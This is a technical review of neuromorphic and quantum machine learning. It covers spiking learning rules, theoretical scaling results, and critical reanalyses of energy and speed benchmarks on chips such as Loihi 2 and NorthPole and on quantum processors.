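In spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), each synapse adjusts itself using only the timing of the spikes on its two sides. Guoqiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo measured this effect in cultured rat neurons in 1998. If the input neuron fires shortly before the receiving neuron, and so may have helped to trigger it, the synapse grows stronger. If it fires shortly afterwards, the synapse weakens. A standard formula for the change, with Δt as the time from the input spike to the output spike, is

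Δw = A₊ exp(−Δt/τ) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋ exp(Δt/τ) if Δt < 0

With A₊ = 0.01, A₋ = 0.012 and τ = 20 milliseconds, an input spike 10 milliseconds before the output spike raises the weight by 0.006, and an input spike 10 milliseconds after the output spike lowers it by 0.007. The rule suits a chip because it stores only a fading trace of recent spikes. It can teach neurons to recognise patterns that recur in their input, but it uses no information about whether the network's answer was right, so it is a poor way to train a deep network for a particular task.

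E-prop, which Guillaume Bellec, Wolfgang Maass and colleagues at Graz University of Technology published in 2020, combines local traces with information about errors. It approximates backpropagation through time without going back through time:

1. Each synapse keeps a fading trace of its input spikes, x(t) = αx(t−1) + S(t), where α is the leak factor and S(t) is 1 when a spike arrives.
2. The synapse multiplies this trace by the neuron's surrogate slope ψ at that moment. The product, called the eligibility trace, estimates how much the weight contributed to the neuron's firing or near-firing.
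3. The output units send their current errors to the neurons, and the errors that reach a neuron add up to its learning signal.
4. Each weight changes by minus the learning rate times the learning signal times the eligibility trace.

In the earlier example, input A spiked at steps 1 and 3 and input B at step 2, with α = 0.9. At step 3 the trace for A is 0.81 + 1 = 1.81 and the trace for B is 0.9. The potential is 1.265, so ψ is 0.075, and the eligibility traces for A and B are 0.136 and 0.068. If the neuron should have stayed silent, its learning signal might be 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, A's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.486 and B's from 0.4 to 0.393. In this small case, backpropagation through time with the same surrogate slope would give identical changes.

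In larger networks, e-prop differs from backpropagation through time because it ignores the effects that a neuron's spike has on its own later activity through other neurons. Its inventors found that it came close to backpropagation through time on speech recognition, but the omitted effects could matter more on tasks that depend on long chains of activity. E-prop's memory use does not grow with the length of the input. However, some neuron models need one trace for every synapse, or 4 gigabytes for a million neurons with 1,000 synapses each. Backpropagation through time uses the same amount to store the neurons' states for 1,000 steps, so with these models e-prop saves memory only on longer sequences.

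A chip that learned in this way could adapt while in use, which Schuman and colleagues give as one reason for interest in the field. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) survey brain-inspired AI, and the critical challenges they list include combining spikes with large pretrained models and letting a system keep learning without losing what it already knows.

### What spiking machines can compute, and at what cost

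In principle, spiking hardware can compute anything an ordinary computer can. *Neuromorphic Computing is Turing-Complete* (2021) proves this with a simple model in which each neuron and each synapse has only two parameters. The proof consists of circuits for the basic operations from which all computable functions can be assembled, and it does not cover the resources a computation needs. *On the computational power and complexity of Spiking Neural Networks* (2020) proposes a model that treats energy as a resource alongside time and space, and begins to classify problems by how much of each they need.

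*Neuromorphic scaling advantages for energy-efficient random walk computation* (2021) argues against expecting exponential speedups from neuromorphic chips, because they largely use the same physics as other classical computers. It instead defines a neuromorphic advantage as a gain in one resource, such as energy, with comparable scaling in the others.

*A Theoretical Framework for Time, Space, and Energy Scaling of Neuromorphic Algorithms* (2025), by James Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories, gives the most detailed account of time, space and energy use. It models an ideal machine in which every neuron and synapse is a separate piece of hardware. The machine's running time depends on the algorithm's depth, the longest chain of steps that must run in sequence. An ordinary parallel computer with enough processors reaches the same limit, so neuromorphic hardware has no general speed advantage.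 It also needs a lot of space, because the whole program must exist as neurons and synapses before it runs. A conventional machine's energy use depends on the number of scheduled operations, while a neuromorphic machine's depends on the number of events that actually happen.

Suppose a simulation divides a surface into a million points, each linked to four neighbours, and runs for 1,000 steps. A program that updates every link at every step performs 4 billion updates. If only a tenth of the links are active at each step, an event-driven machine handles 400 million events, a tenfold saving that stays the same however long the simulation runs. If activity instead halves every 10 steps as the simulation settles, the total is only about 60 million events. Running the simulation for longer adds almost no events, so the saving grows with the length of the run. Aimone proved that energy scales better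 in this second case, where activity becomes an ever smaller share of the network's possible activity. A conventional program could also skip the settled points, but it would need extra computation to keep track of them.

Aimone lists several promising uses of neuromorphic hardware, including graph search, iterative solvers, random sampling and recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back into themselves. The layers of ordinary neural networks are a poor fit. A dense layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs almost 17 million synapses in hardware and uses each of them once per input. If a constant fraction is active, the energy grows with the number of connections, as it does on a GPU.

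Real chips fall short of the ideal machine. The neurons on a core take turns, so a step may take longer by a factor equal to the number of neurons on the core. Aimone notes that spikes sent between chips use more energy than those within a core. Energy also depends on how far signals travel. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), spreading small memories across a flat chip makes communication energy grow as N² with network size N, while stacking the memory in three dimensions could bring this close to N^1.5. For a network 100 times larger, the energy would then rise about 1,000-fold instead of 10,000-fold. This requires spikes sparse enough to keep the stack from overheating.

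Neurons may also allow better algorithms. Aimone notes that circuits of threshold units can be shallower than conventional ones by a logarithmic factor, which would save time and energy. *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* (2021) cites an argument by Maass that spiking networks can do some computations with fewer units than other neural networks. For AI, Aimone considers recurrent networks the more natural candidates because they reuse the same hardware at every step. It is still unclear whether they can keep their activity sparse enough to save energy at scale while matching their competitors' performance.

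## Measurements on neuromorphic chips

Measurements on physical chips include energy that operation counts leave out, such as the energy used to carry signals between chips and to power idle circuits. But the results also depend on which machine the experimenters compare the chip with and how well they program that machine. Many tests report only dynamic energy, which is the energy a chip uses above its idle level. Total energy also includes static energy, and it can be many times higher than dynamic energy when a chip has little to do.

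Most of the recent tests use Loihi 2, Intel's second neuromorphic research chip. It holds up to a million neurons and 120 million synapses, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. Its spikes can carry whole numbers, so a neuron can send a value in one message instead of spreading it over many time steps.

### A language model on Loihi 2

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to the chip. The model came from *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling* (2024), whose design avoids matrix multiplication. Every weight is −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale, so the chip only has to add, subtract or skip each input. The design also drops attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, and with it the key-value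 cache. Each layer instead keeps a state of 1,024 numbers and updates each of them with

h(t) = f(t) × h(t−1) + (1 − f(t)) × c(t)

The layer computes the new content c(t) from the current token, and f(t), between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state to keep. For example, if a number in the old state is 0.8, the new content is 0.2 and f is 0.9, the updated number is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. This resembles the leaky update of a spiking neuron. The state stays the same size however long the text gets.

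The researchers put each of the model's 24 blocks of layers on its own chip. They compared the system with two transformers running on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU computer for robots and other devices. The ranges in the table cover texts of 500 to 16,000 tokens.

| Machine and model | Writing: tokens per second | Writing: energy per token | Reading: tokens per second | Reading: energy per token |
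|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Loihi 2 chips, 370 million parameters | 41.5 | 405 mJ | 6,632 | 3.7 mJ |
| Jetson, Llama-style model, 400 million | 12.8–15.2 | 719–1,200 mJ | 849–3,153 | 6.8–11.7 mJ |
| Jetson, Qwen model, 500 million | 12.6–15.4 | 785–1,200 mJ | 627–3,861 | 4.4–17.9 mJ |

The main result, which the researchers call preliminary, is up to three times the throughput with half the energy. The table supports this for generating text, but for reading the prompt, the advantage depends on the prompt's length. Against the Qwen model at 8,000 tokens, Loihi 2 was 1.7 times faster and used 16% less energy, which is less than the doubling the paper's text reports.

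Both machines served one user at a time, as they would in a portable device, but the comparison favoured Loihi 2 in other ways. The Loihi version of the model was less accurate than the Qwen model, averaging 39.8% against 51.1% on six multiple-choice tests where random guessing would score about 33%. The 39.8% comes from a GPU simulating the chip's arithmetic, although the researchers checked that one block on the chip closely matched the simulation.

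The Jetson also used 16-bit weights and seems to have run far below its potential. Its memory can deliver at least 68 gigabytes per second, and 400 million 16-bit weights take up 0.8 gigabytes. Reading them once per token would allow about 85 tokens per second, but the researchers measured only 15.

The Loihi 2 system lacked the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. The output layer alone would fill seven more chips. If power rose in proportion to the number of chips, each generated token would take about 520 millijoules, and the energy saving over the Llama-style model at its best would shrink from 44% to 27%.

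Before building the full 24-chip system, the researchers estimated its performance from one block on one chip. They expected 71 tokens per second at 59 millijoules per token, but the full system used nearly seven times as much energy per token. It was also slower than estimated, partly because of traffic between chips. The researchers expect further work to bring the energy use closer to the estimate.

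Writing a token also takes about 110 times as much energy as reading one, because each new token must pass through all the chips before the next can start. While one chip works, the other 23 sit idle but still draw static power. When the system reads a prompt, a new token enters at every step, so all the chips work at once.

### A faster version that has not run on the chip

Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, retrained the same model so that more of its values are exactly zero, which Loihi 2 can skip. They replaced each input x to a layer with

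sign(x) × max(|x| − Δ, 0)

and let training choose the threshold Δ. With Δ = 0.3, an input of 0.2 becomes 0 and an input of −0.8 becomes −0.5. The sparsest version needs about a fifth of the multiply-adds in the blocks, and its average score on four tests fell from 41.9% to 39.7%.

They did not run this model on the chips. Instead, they multiplied the measured speed of the original by

1 / (0.8 + 0.2ρ) × 1/r

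where r is the share of multiply-adds that remain and ρ is the share of nonzero values among those that pass between chips. With r = 0.20 and ρ = 0.67, the speedup is 5.4 times, or 224 tokens per second at 75 millijoules each. The formula assumes that time and energy fall in step with the multiply-adds. Some work, such as synchronising the cores, does not shrink in this way, and the earlier single-chip estimate shows how far such projections can miss.

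The paper's largest figures, 37 times the throughput of an edge GPU with a sixteenth of the energy, come from reading a 500-token prompt, where the Jetson is least efficient. At 8,000 tokens, the same projection gives six times the throughput with a quarter of the energy. Later citations can easily mix up projected and measured figures. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) reports up to 10 times less energy and four times the throughput for Loihi 2 compared with edge GPUs, which is closer to the single-chip estimate than to the results from 24 chips.

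### IBM's NorthPole

IBM has tested larger models on NorthPole, a chip from Modha's group, which also developed TrueNorth. NorthPole keeps memory beside computation, as neuromorphic chips do, but it does not use spikes. Its 256 cores multiply ordinary low-precision numbers, and it has 224 megabytes of on-chip memory.

In *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024) ran a model with 3 billion parameters spread across 16 NorthPole cards, then compared it with the same model on four types of Nvidia GPU, including the H100 and the low-power L4. The energy figures below are calculated from their throughput and power measurements.

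| Machine | Users served at once | Time between tokens for each user | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 NorthPole cards | 28 | 1.0 ms | 24 mJ |
| H100 | 1 | 2.5 ms | 1,720 mJ |
| H100 | 16 | 4.8 ms | 210 mJ |
| L4 | 64 | 46 ms | 52 mJ |

IBM's headline figure for NorthPole is an energy efficiency 72.7 times that of an H100 GPU serving one user, a workload that leaves most of the GPU's arithmetic circuits unused. Against an L4 GPU serving 64 users, NorthPole is 2.2 times as efficient, although the L4's users wait 47 times longer for each token. NorthPole's advantage is therefore largest for tasks that need very fast replies.

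The two versions of the model scored almost the same on a code-writing test, 29.2% on NorthPole and 30.0% on the GPUs. NorthPole used 4-bit numbers for most of the model and 8-bit numbers in the output layer and the activation function. The GPUs used 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations because the researchers found no GPU software for 4-bit activations. They measured the power of the NorthPole cards but used one fixed figure for each GPU, which may overstate the energy used by a lightly loaded GPU. NorthPole was at a disadvantage because it was made with an older 12-nanometre process.

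IBM's results also cast doubt on one of the comparisons for Loihi 2. Abreu and colleagues report that an H100 generates 13 tokens per second with their 370-million-parameter model, a third of Loihi 2's speed. IBM got 406 tokens per second from an H100 with a model eight times larger, so the slow result is probably due more to the software than to the GPU.

NorthPole stores the whole model and its key-value cache on the chips, so large models need many cards. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters takes 84 cards, and one with 120 billion takes 440 cards in 28 servers. The smaller model's 4-bit weights fill 4 of the about 19 gigabytes on its 84 cards. Much of the rest holds the caches of up to 28 users, with at most 2,048 tokens each. A context of 128,000 tokens would need a cache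 62 times larger per user. A full rack of 288 cards draws 30 kilowatts and runs three copies of the 8-billion-parameter model.

### Spiking models on GPUs

Some much larger models use spikes but run on GPUs, so their results are weak evidence about neuromorphic hardware. *SpikingBrain* (2025) describes models of 7 billion and 76 billion parameters that ran on a cluster of several hundred GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of 5 billion parameters. Given a text of 4 million tokens, the model began its answer 10 times sooner than a standard transformer, but the gain came from more efficient forms of attention on Nvidia A100 GPUs. The paper's only result for neuromorphic chips is a simulation in which spikes cut power by 46.5% compared with 8-bit arithmetic.

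Spikes can make a model slower on a GPU. In *SymbolicLight V1*, Liu (2026) trained a spiking model with 194 million parameters and compared it with a GPT-2 model of similar size on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti. The spiking model generated 22.8 tokens per second, compared with 91.5 for the GPT-2 model. By a rough estimate, it also used three times as much energy per token.

About 90% of the spiking encoder's outputs were zero, but the GPU code multiplied by the zeros anyway. The code also had to update the spiking neurons one token at a time. The spiking model predicted text slightly worse, with a perplexity of 8.9 against 8.3. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better.

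### Sensing and control

Neuromorphic chips should do better on small networks that process a steady stream of sensor data. In *Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring* (2026), a network on Loihi 2 checked machine sounds for signs of faults. It used 0.0426 millijoules of dynamic energy per sample, compared with 5.35 for a V100S GPU and 20.16 for a Xeon processor. The GPU and the Xeon are data-centre chips from 2019 and 2014, and a network this small leaves them mostly idle.

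Because of static power, the system's total energy per sample was roughly 100 times its dynamic energy. The network needs only 74 cores of one chip, but it ran on a 16-chip system that draws 16 watts when idle, and the paper's figures imply a dynamic power of only about 0.15 watts. The researchers project that a single chip would draw 1.93 watts in total, which is still 13 times the dynamic power.

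A robot-control test shows why the comparison should include accuracy. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Robot Control with Intel's Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Hardware*, Stewart, Leontie and colleagues (2025) used Loihi 2 to steer a simulated Astrobee, a free-flying robot on the International Space Station. They trained an ordinary network of about 5,000 weights, then converted it so that a neuron sends a message only when its value has changed by more than 0.1 since its last message. The table gives averages for ten random manoeuvres of up to half a metre in each direction.

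| | Quadro RTX 8000 GPU | Loihi 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy per decision | 0.217 J | 0.013 J |
| Dynamic energy per decision | 0.069 J | 0.008 J |
| Time per decision | 4.9 ms | 4.3 ms |
| Final position error | 6 cm | 40 cm |
| Final orientation error | 0.6° | 9.1° |

Loihi 2 used 17 times less energy than the GPU, but it left the robot far from its target. The conversion may partly explain this error, because small corrections never reach the next layer. The GPU was also a poor baseline for this job. The researchers used it because the simulator requires one, but a cheap microcontroller could do 5,000 multiply-adds in under a millisecond, with far less energy than either machine.

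GPUs do badly in many of these tests mainly because of the time they take to launch programs, not the time they spend on arithmetic. A GPU must launch a small program for each piece of work, and each launch takes about 10 microseconds, according to *A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2* (2025). The spiking networks in that study needed three launches per time step, so 100 steps would take at least 3 milliseconds however small the network. The researchers also ran the Jetson on up to 128 inputs at once to find its lowest energy per input, which is a fairer test when inputs can wait to be processed together.

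The faster machine does not always use less energy. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) compared a GPU with Loihi 2 on a method that describes an image with as few building blocks as possible. The GPU finished sooner, but Loihi 2 used much less dynamic energy.

Other studies measure only part of the work:

- *Neuromorphic visual attention for Sign-language recognition on SpiNNaker* (2026) ran its network on SpiNNaker chips, which simulate neurons in software on small ARM processors. Its energy figure is still a calculation, which allows 8 nanojoules for each synaptic event and leaves out idle power. That is about 1,700 times Horowitz's figure for a 32-bit multiply-add.
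- *Frequency Matching in Spiking Neural Networks for mmWave Sensing* (2026) timed only the final, spiking part of a radar-sensing network on the Darwin3 chip.
- *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) measured the set-up separately. Running the network on one SpiNNaker2 chip took less energy than on an RTX 4070 GPU. But loading the network and reading out the results took 10 to 100 times as much energy as on the GPU or an ordinary processor. The chip therefore suits networks that stay loaded for a long time.

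### Learning on the chip

The best-controlled comparison involves learning from examples one at a time without forgetting earlier ones. In *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2025) taught the chip to recognise 40 kinds of household object in video. An ordinary network on a GPU first turned each video frame into 1,280 numbers, called features. The chip then compared these features with stored examples, called prototypes, each held in the input weights of one neuron.

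The neurons find the closest prototype by racing. Each neuron's potential starts from the similarity y between its prototype and the frame and rises by a fixed amount β at every step, so the neuron fires after

t = (threshold − y) / β

steps, rounded up. With a threshold of 1 and β = 0.05, a similarity of 0.9 leads to a spike after 2 steps and a similarity of 0.6 after 8. The first spike silences the other neurons. If no neuron fires in time, or the answer is wrong, an unused neuron copies the frame's features into its weights as a new prototype.

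The table compares this method with others on a Jetson Orin Nano. Replay keeps old examples and retrains on them, and SLDA is a statistical method that also tracks how the features vary together. Each time and energy figure covers one prediction and one update.

| Method and machine | Final accuracy | Time | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, Loihi 2 | 90.0% | 0.33 ms | 0.05 mJ |
| Prototypes, Jetson processor | 93.0% | 0.54 ms | 3.52 mJ |
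| Prototypes, Jetson GPU | 93.0% | 1.39 ms | 9.15 mJ |
| Replay, Jetson GPU | 90.8% | 2.41 ms | 17.04 mJ |
| SLDA, Jetson GPU | 96.2% | 2.15 ms | 20.17 mJ |

The paper's main result is that the chip used 341 times less energy than Replay on the GPU. The fairest comparison is with the same method on the Jetson's processor. Here the chip used 70 times less energy, but it was only 1.6 times faster and lost 3 percentage points in accuracy. It saved energy even though it performed more than six times as many operations as the Jetson did for the same method, because each operation took place next to the memory holding its weight and used very little power.

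Learning accounts for a small part of the task's energy use. On the Jetson's GPU, extracting the features took 6.7 millijoules of dynamic energy even with 8-bit numbers, compared with 1.15 millijoules for the prototype update. If learning took no energy, the total would fall by about 15%. The neuromorphic chip runs a simplified version of the method that never adjusts a prototype after storing it, so it needs about twice as many prototypes as the full version, which runs only in simulation.

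Hajizada, Neumeier and colleagues (2026) put the feature extraction on Loihi 2 as well. Their system, CLANE, learns to recognise human actions from event cameras, which report only changes in brightness. It reached 70.4% accuracy on 50 actions, with more than 100 times less energy and 16 times less delay than a comparable system on an edge GPU.

In *All On-Board* (2026), a Loihi 2 chip simulated a moving cart and learned by trial and error to balance a pole on it. The chip drew 600 times less power than an ordinary processor and updated its weights 2.8 times faster, so it used over 1,000 times less energy. The researchers did not formally compare it with a GPU because they had no GPU version with the same simulated cart and low-precision arithmetic.

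These are small learning problems. The pole-balancing program uses four numbers to choose between two actions, and the object-recognition test trains only the last layer of its network. The tests show that a chip can adapt while in use, using little energy, but they do not show whether it could train a large model.

### Memristor chips, noise and drift

Analog in-memory chips multiply and add inside the memory itself. One of them, NeuRRAM, which Weier Wan and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2022, has 3 million memristors. It classified 85.7% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, about as well as software with 4-bit weights. In 2023 Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM described a chip with 35 million phase-change devices, each containing a small piece of material that conducts better as more of it crystallises. Five of these chips held a speech-recognition network of 45 million weights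 and nearly matched the software version's accuracy. That network is about a sixtieth the size of the language model in IBM's first NorthPole test.

Small device errors matter most when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a column adds 1,000 products of size 1, of which 505 are positive and 495 negative, for a total of 10. If each conductance is off by a random 3%, the total is off by about 0.03 × √1,000 = 0.95, or nearly 10%.

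Phase-change devices also drift. Their conductance G falls with time t after programming, roughly as

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^(−ν)

with ν around 0.05. A conductance measured one minute after programming would lose about 30% in a day and 48% in a year. The chip can multiply every result by a common factor to make up for the average loss, but ν differs between devices, so the weights still drift apart. Engineers therefore train networks to tolerate noise, use several devices for each weight, or reprogram the devices from time to time.

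### Scientific computing

Neuromorphic chips are well suited to simulating nervous systems. In *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), a Loihi-2 chip simulated the nervous system of a worm with about 300 neurons. It ran the smallest of three models 514 times faster than NEURON, a standard neuroscience simulator, did on a Jetson computer, and the full network 1,211 times faster. Simulating the full network took less than 0.05% of the energy NEURON used, mainly because the chip finished sooner.

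The chip's running time grew by less than 6% from the smallest model to the largest because its cores work in parallel, while NEURON's kept rising. But NEURON is a general program for detailed models of cells, and a GPU simulator written for this network might narrow the gap considerably.

At Sandia National Laboratories, Bradley Theilman and James Aimone used Loihi 2 to solve partial differential equations, which describe heat, stress and many other physical processes. They published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. It uses the finite element method, which divides an object into a mesh and turns the equation into a linear system Ax = b, with an unknown for each mesh point. For a rod with three inner points, cold ends and a heat source in the middle, the system could be

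2x₁ − x₂ = 0

−x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ = 1

−x₂ + 2x₃ = 0

The solution is (0.5, 1, 0.5). Each equation involves only neighbouring points, so in a large mesh nearly all the entries of A are zero.

On the chip, a small group of neurons represents each point, and the synapses between groups carry the entries of A. The spikes push the estimates up or down until Ax is close to b. For the Poisson equation, which describes steady heat flow among other things, the method reached useful accuracy, and its speed rose almost in proportion to the number of cores. These results support Aimone's argument that iterative solvers are a promising use of neuromorphic hardware, but they do not show that Loihi 2 beats a GPU running a mature solver.

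### NeuroBench

Apart from the two Loihi 2 studies of the same language model, no two of the tests above share a task, so their results can't rank one chip against another. *NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common set of tests. Its many contributors include Mike Davies of Intel and staff of SpiNNcloud Systems, which builds machines from SpiNNaker2 chips.

NeuroBench has two tracks. The algorithm track tests networks without special hardware. The metrics are accuracy, memory use, the share of values that are zero and the number of synaptic operations, with multiply-adds counted separately from plain additions. The tasks include learning new spoken words from a few examples, detecting objects with an event camera and predicting a monkey's movements from recordings of its brain. Researchers can use this track to compare network designs, but its operation counts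 have the same weakness as the energy calculations in the previous section.

The system track measures the time and energy complete devices need to perform a task. Its tasks include recognising places from background sound and solving an optimisation problem of the kind quantum annealers are used for. With a fixed task and a required accuracy, a result like the Astrobee test could not count as a saving, because the robot missed its target. Shared tasks also let GPU specialists submit their own best results, so comparisons would depend less on how much effort neuromorphic researchers put into programming GPUs.

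### Engineering limits

Memory on the chip is the tightest limit. The 370-million-parameter model took 24 chips even without its output layer, so each chip held at most about 15 million parameters. At that density, the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section would need more than 4,500 chips, about twice the estimate given there and about four times the number in Hala Point, the largest Loihi 2 machine. About 35% of the smaller model's weights are zero, but storing only the nonzero weights would take 7.5 times as much memory, because each would need an address.

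Neuromorphic chips often run out of room for connections before they run out of neurons. *The More the Merrier* (2026) describes a robot-control network of 30,000 neurons. Its neurons alone would fit on four Loihi 2 cores, but its synapses take up so much room that it needs far more. In the continual-learning system, each prototype neuron must be able to silence all the others, so 300 prototypes need about 90,000 connections and 5,000 would need 25 million. Hajizada, Rager and colleagues suggest sending the silencing signal through one central neuron instead. They also found that updating a single prototype took as long as updating all of them, because the chip's learning circuits read every adjustable synapse first.

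Programming the chips also takes a lot of specialist work. Abreu and colleagues wrote low-level code for the neurons, replaced one standard function with a small look-up table and computed square roots by repeated correction, because the chip's cores work only with whole numbers. Intel's *Neuromorphic Computing* presents Lava, an open-source framework for such programs, but the control software used in the language-model test is available only to members of Intel's research community. In the robot-control study, the compiler sometimes divided the same network differently among the cores from one run to the next, which makes results harder to reproduce.

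Standard transformers fit these chips poorly. A synapse multiplies a changing input by a stored weight, but attention multiplies two sets of numbers that both change with every token. The key-value cache also grows with the text, while each core's memory is fixed. Rescaling a layer's values also requires a total over all 1,024 of them, so Loihi 2 uses extra neurons that receive a signal from every neuron in the layer. Researchers therefore change the model to suit the chip, as Abreu and colleagues did. On the six tests, their model for Loihi 2 scored 39.8%, slightly below the 41.1% scored by a transformer of the same size.

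NorthPole can run transformers because it multiplies ordinary numbers and has enough memory for short texts. It also avoids much of the idle time that raised Loihi 2's energy per token. In its test, IBM divided 28 users into 14 groups and processed a different group at each stage of the model at the same time, so the cards always had work. A Loihi 2 system could serve several users similarly, but its cores would have to store a separate state for each one.

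## Experiments on quantum processors

Most proofs about quantum computers assume error-free machines, so experiments on today's noisy devices test how much of a proven advantage remains in practice. The largest gains so far have come from measuring quantum systems, where the data are quantum from the start.

### Learning from quantum data

In 2022 Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues tested the two-copy method, which stores two copies of a quantum state and measures them together, on one of Google's superconducting chips. For states of 20 qubits, it needed about 10⁵ times fewer samples than conventional measurement. Liu, Brunel and colleagues obtained a much larger saving with light instead of qubits in *Quantum learning advantage on a scalable photonic platform* (*Science*, September 2025).

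The task was to learn how an unknown process disturbs a train of light pulses, called modes. Each pulse has two adjustable quantities, x and p, which are the parts of its wave in step and out of step with a reference beam. The process shifts both at random, and the shifts of different pulses may be related. One sample is one passage of the whole train. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes this hard, because nobody can measure both x and p of a single pulse exactly. But the principle does allow exact values for the difference x₁ − x₂ and the sum p₁ + p₂ of two pulses, and the experiment uses this loophole:

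1. Two light sources produce squeezed light, in which one quantity has less noise than usual and the other has more. Combining the two beams entangles each pulse in a probe beam with a partner in a memory beam.
2. The probe pulses pass through the process, which shifts them. Their partners do not.
3. The researchers recombine the beams and measure one combination of the x values and one of the p values. Without the process, both results would be close to zero, so they consist of the shift and a little leftover noise.
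4. A classical computer averages many samples to estimate the process's characteristic function, λ(β). This is the Fourier transform of the distribution of shifts, and its values at large β hold the fine detail.

The number of samples needed grows roughly as

N ~ exp(2e^(−2r) |β|²)

where r is the strength of the squeezing. The |β|² that the researchers needed to reach was proportional to the number of pulses. At their strongest setting, e^(−2r) was about a third, so entanglement divided the exponent by three and the number of samples fell to roughly its cube root.

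With 100 pulses, the entangled scheme needed about 10⁷ samples, which take about a quarter of an hour to collect. The same set-up without squeezing would need an estimated 7.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, or more than 20 million years. The ratio is the widely quoted 11.8 orders of magnitude. But the larger number is extrapolated from tests with fewer pulses and describes only one scheme without entanglement. The proven minimum for all schemes without entanglement was only a little over five orders of magnitude above the entangled result, and it did not strictly apply, because it covers learners that can handle a wider family of processes than the experiment involved.

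To get a provable advantage, the researchers turned the task into a game. A dealer prepares a process whose characteristic function has either two hidden peaks or none, and waits until the player has finished measuring to reveal where the peaks would be. With 120 pulses and 10⁵ samples, collected in 12 seconds, the entangled player guessed correctly 56.3% of the time, only slightly better than tossing a coin. A player without entanglement would need at least 1.6 × 10¹⁴ samples to do as well, 9.2 orders of magnitude more, which would take more than 600 years.

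The researchers created the random shifts themselves with a modulated laser beam. Similar shifts occur in gravitational-wave detectors and searches for dark matter, but nobody has yet used the method to find an unknown signal in either. The experiment also worked despite losing about 20% of the light, which suggests that such uses do not require perfect equipment.

### Learning from ordinary data

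Quantum models have done much worse on the records, images and recordings that most machine learning uses. One popular design is the quantum support vector machine. A support vector machine classifies items by comparing them with examples, using a similarity score called a kernel. In the quantum version, a circuit encodes each item as a quantum state, and the score is the overlap between two states. The simplest circuit rotates one qubit by an angle equal to the data value, so items with values 0.2 and 1.0 have a similarity of cos²(0.4) = 0.85. A classical computer can calculate this score instantly, so a quantum computer could help only with circuits that are hard to simulate.

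*Quantum Machine Learning in 2026* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a comparison of quantum and classical classifiers on five datasets, published by Sheoran and colleagues in *Scientific Reports* in December 2025. Logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, did best on three datasets. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, did best on the fourth, and a quantum support vector machine did best on the fifth. A trained quantum circuit classified only 14% to 23% of wines correctly into three classes, which is worse than guessing.

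Classical models also outperformed quantum ones in two other recent tests. *Quantum AI in Speech Emotion Recognition* compared three quantum classifiers with a classical neural network. The quantum models recognised the speaker's emotion in 41.5% to 43.0% of recordings and the classical one in 73.9%, even though the researchers simulated the quantum circuits without noise. *PerioTwin-DeltaCRED* tested models that predict how patients will respond to treatment for gum disease. The score was the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best quantum model scored 0.633 and logistic regression 0.692.

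In the broadest comparison, from 2024, Joseph Bowles, Shahnawaz Ahmed and Maria Schuld of the quantum computing company Xanadu tested 12 quantum models on 160 datasets in simulation. Standard classical models did better overall. Removing entanglement from the quantum models often left their accuracy unchanged or improved it, so what they learned probably did not depend on quantum effects.

One result on ordinary data is still in dispute. In September 2025 the bank HSBC and IBM reported that features produced by an IBM quantum processor improved predictions of bond trades by up to 34%. But Ivezic notes that the improvement appeared only with the noisy hardware, not in a noiseless simulation of the same circuits. The researchers also did not rule out that a classical source of randomness would have worked equally well. Nobody has explained or replicated the result.

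### Why small tests mislead

Researchers often choose small datasets because simulating a quantum circuit is slow and real processors have few qubits. On a small test set, a quantum method can easily outperform a classical one by chance. *A large scale statistical analysis of quantum and classical neural networks* describes an earlier study in which a quantum method on real hardware classified 93.3% of wines correctly, compared with 90% for a classical support vector machine. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 30 wines, in which the difference would be a single wine. On a breast cancer dataset, the same study's scores ranged from 80% to 100% and were all multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 test cases.

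Trying many models makes the problem worse. Suppose ten models would each classify 85% of new cases correctly in the long run. On a test set of 20 cases, each has an 18% chance of getting at least 19 right. If their errors are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one scores 95% or more. A researcher who reports only the best model would then present a lucky result as an improvement of at least 10 percentage points.

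The classical baselines are often weak too. Well-tuned classical methods usually classify more than 95% of cases correctly on the wine and breast cancer data, so the classical scores of 90% and 85% were easy to beat. Researchers also tend to shrink the data to fit the quantum circuit and then give the classical model the same reduced data. In the gum disease test, a random forest limited to the six numbers that the quantum models received scored 0.657, below the 0.692 that logistic regression reached with all the data.

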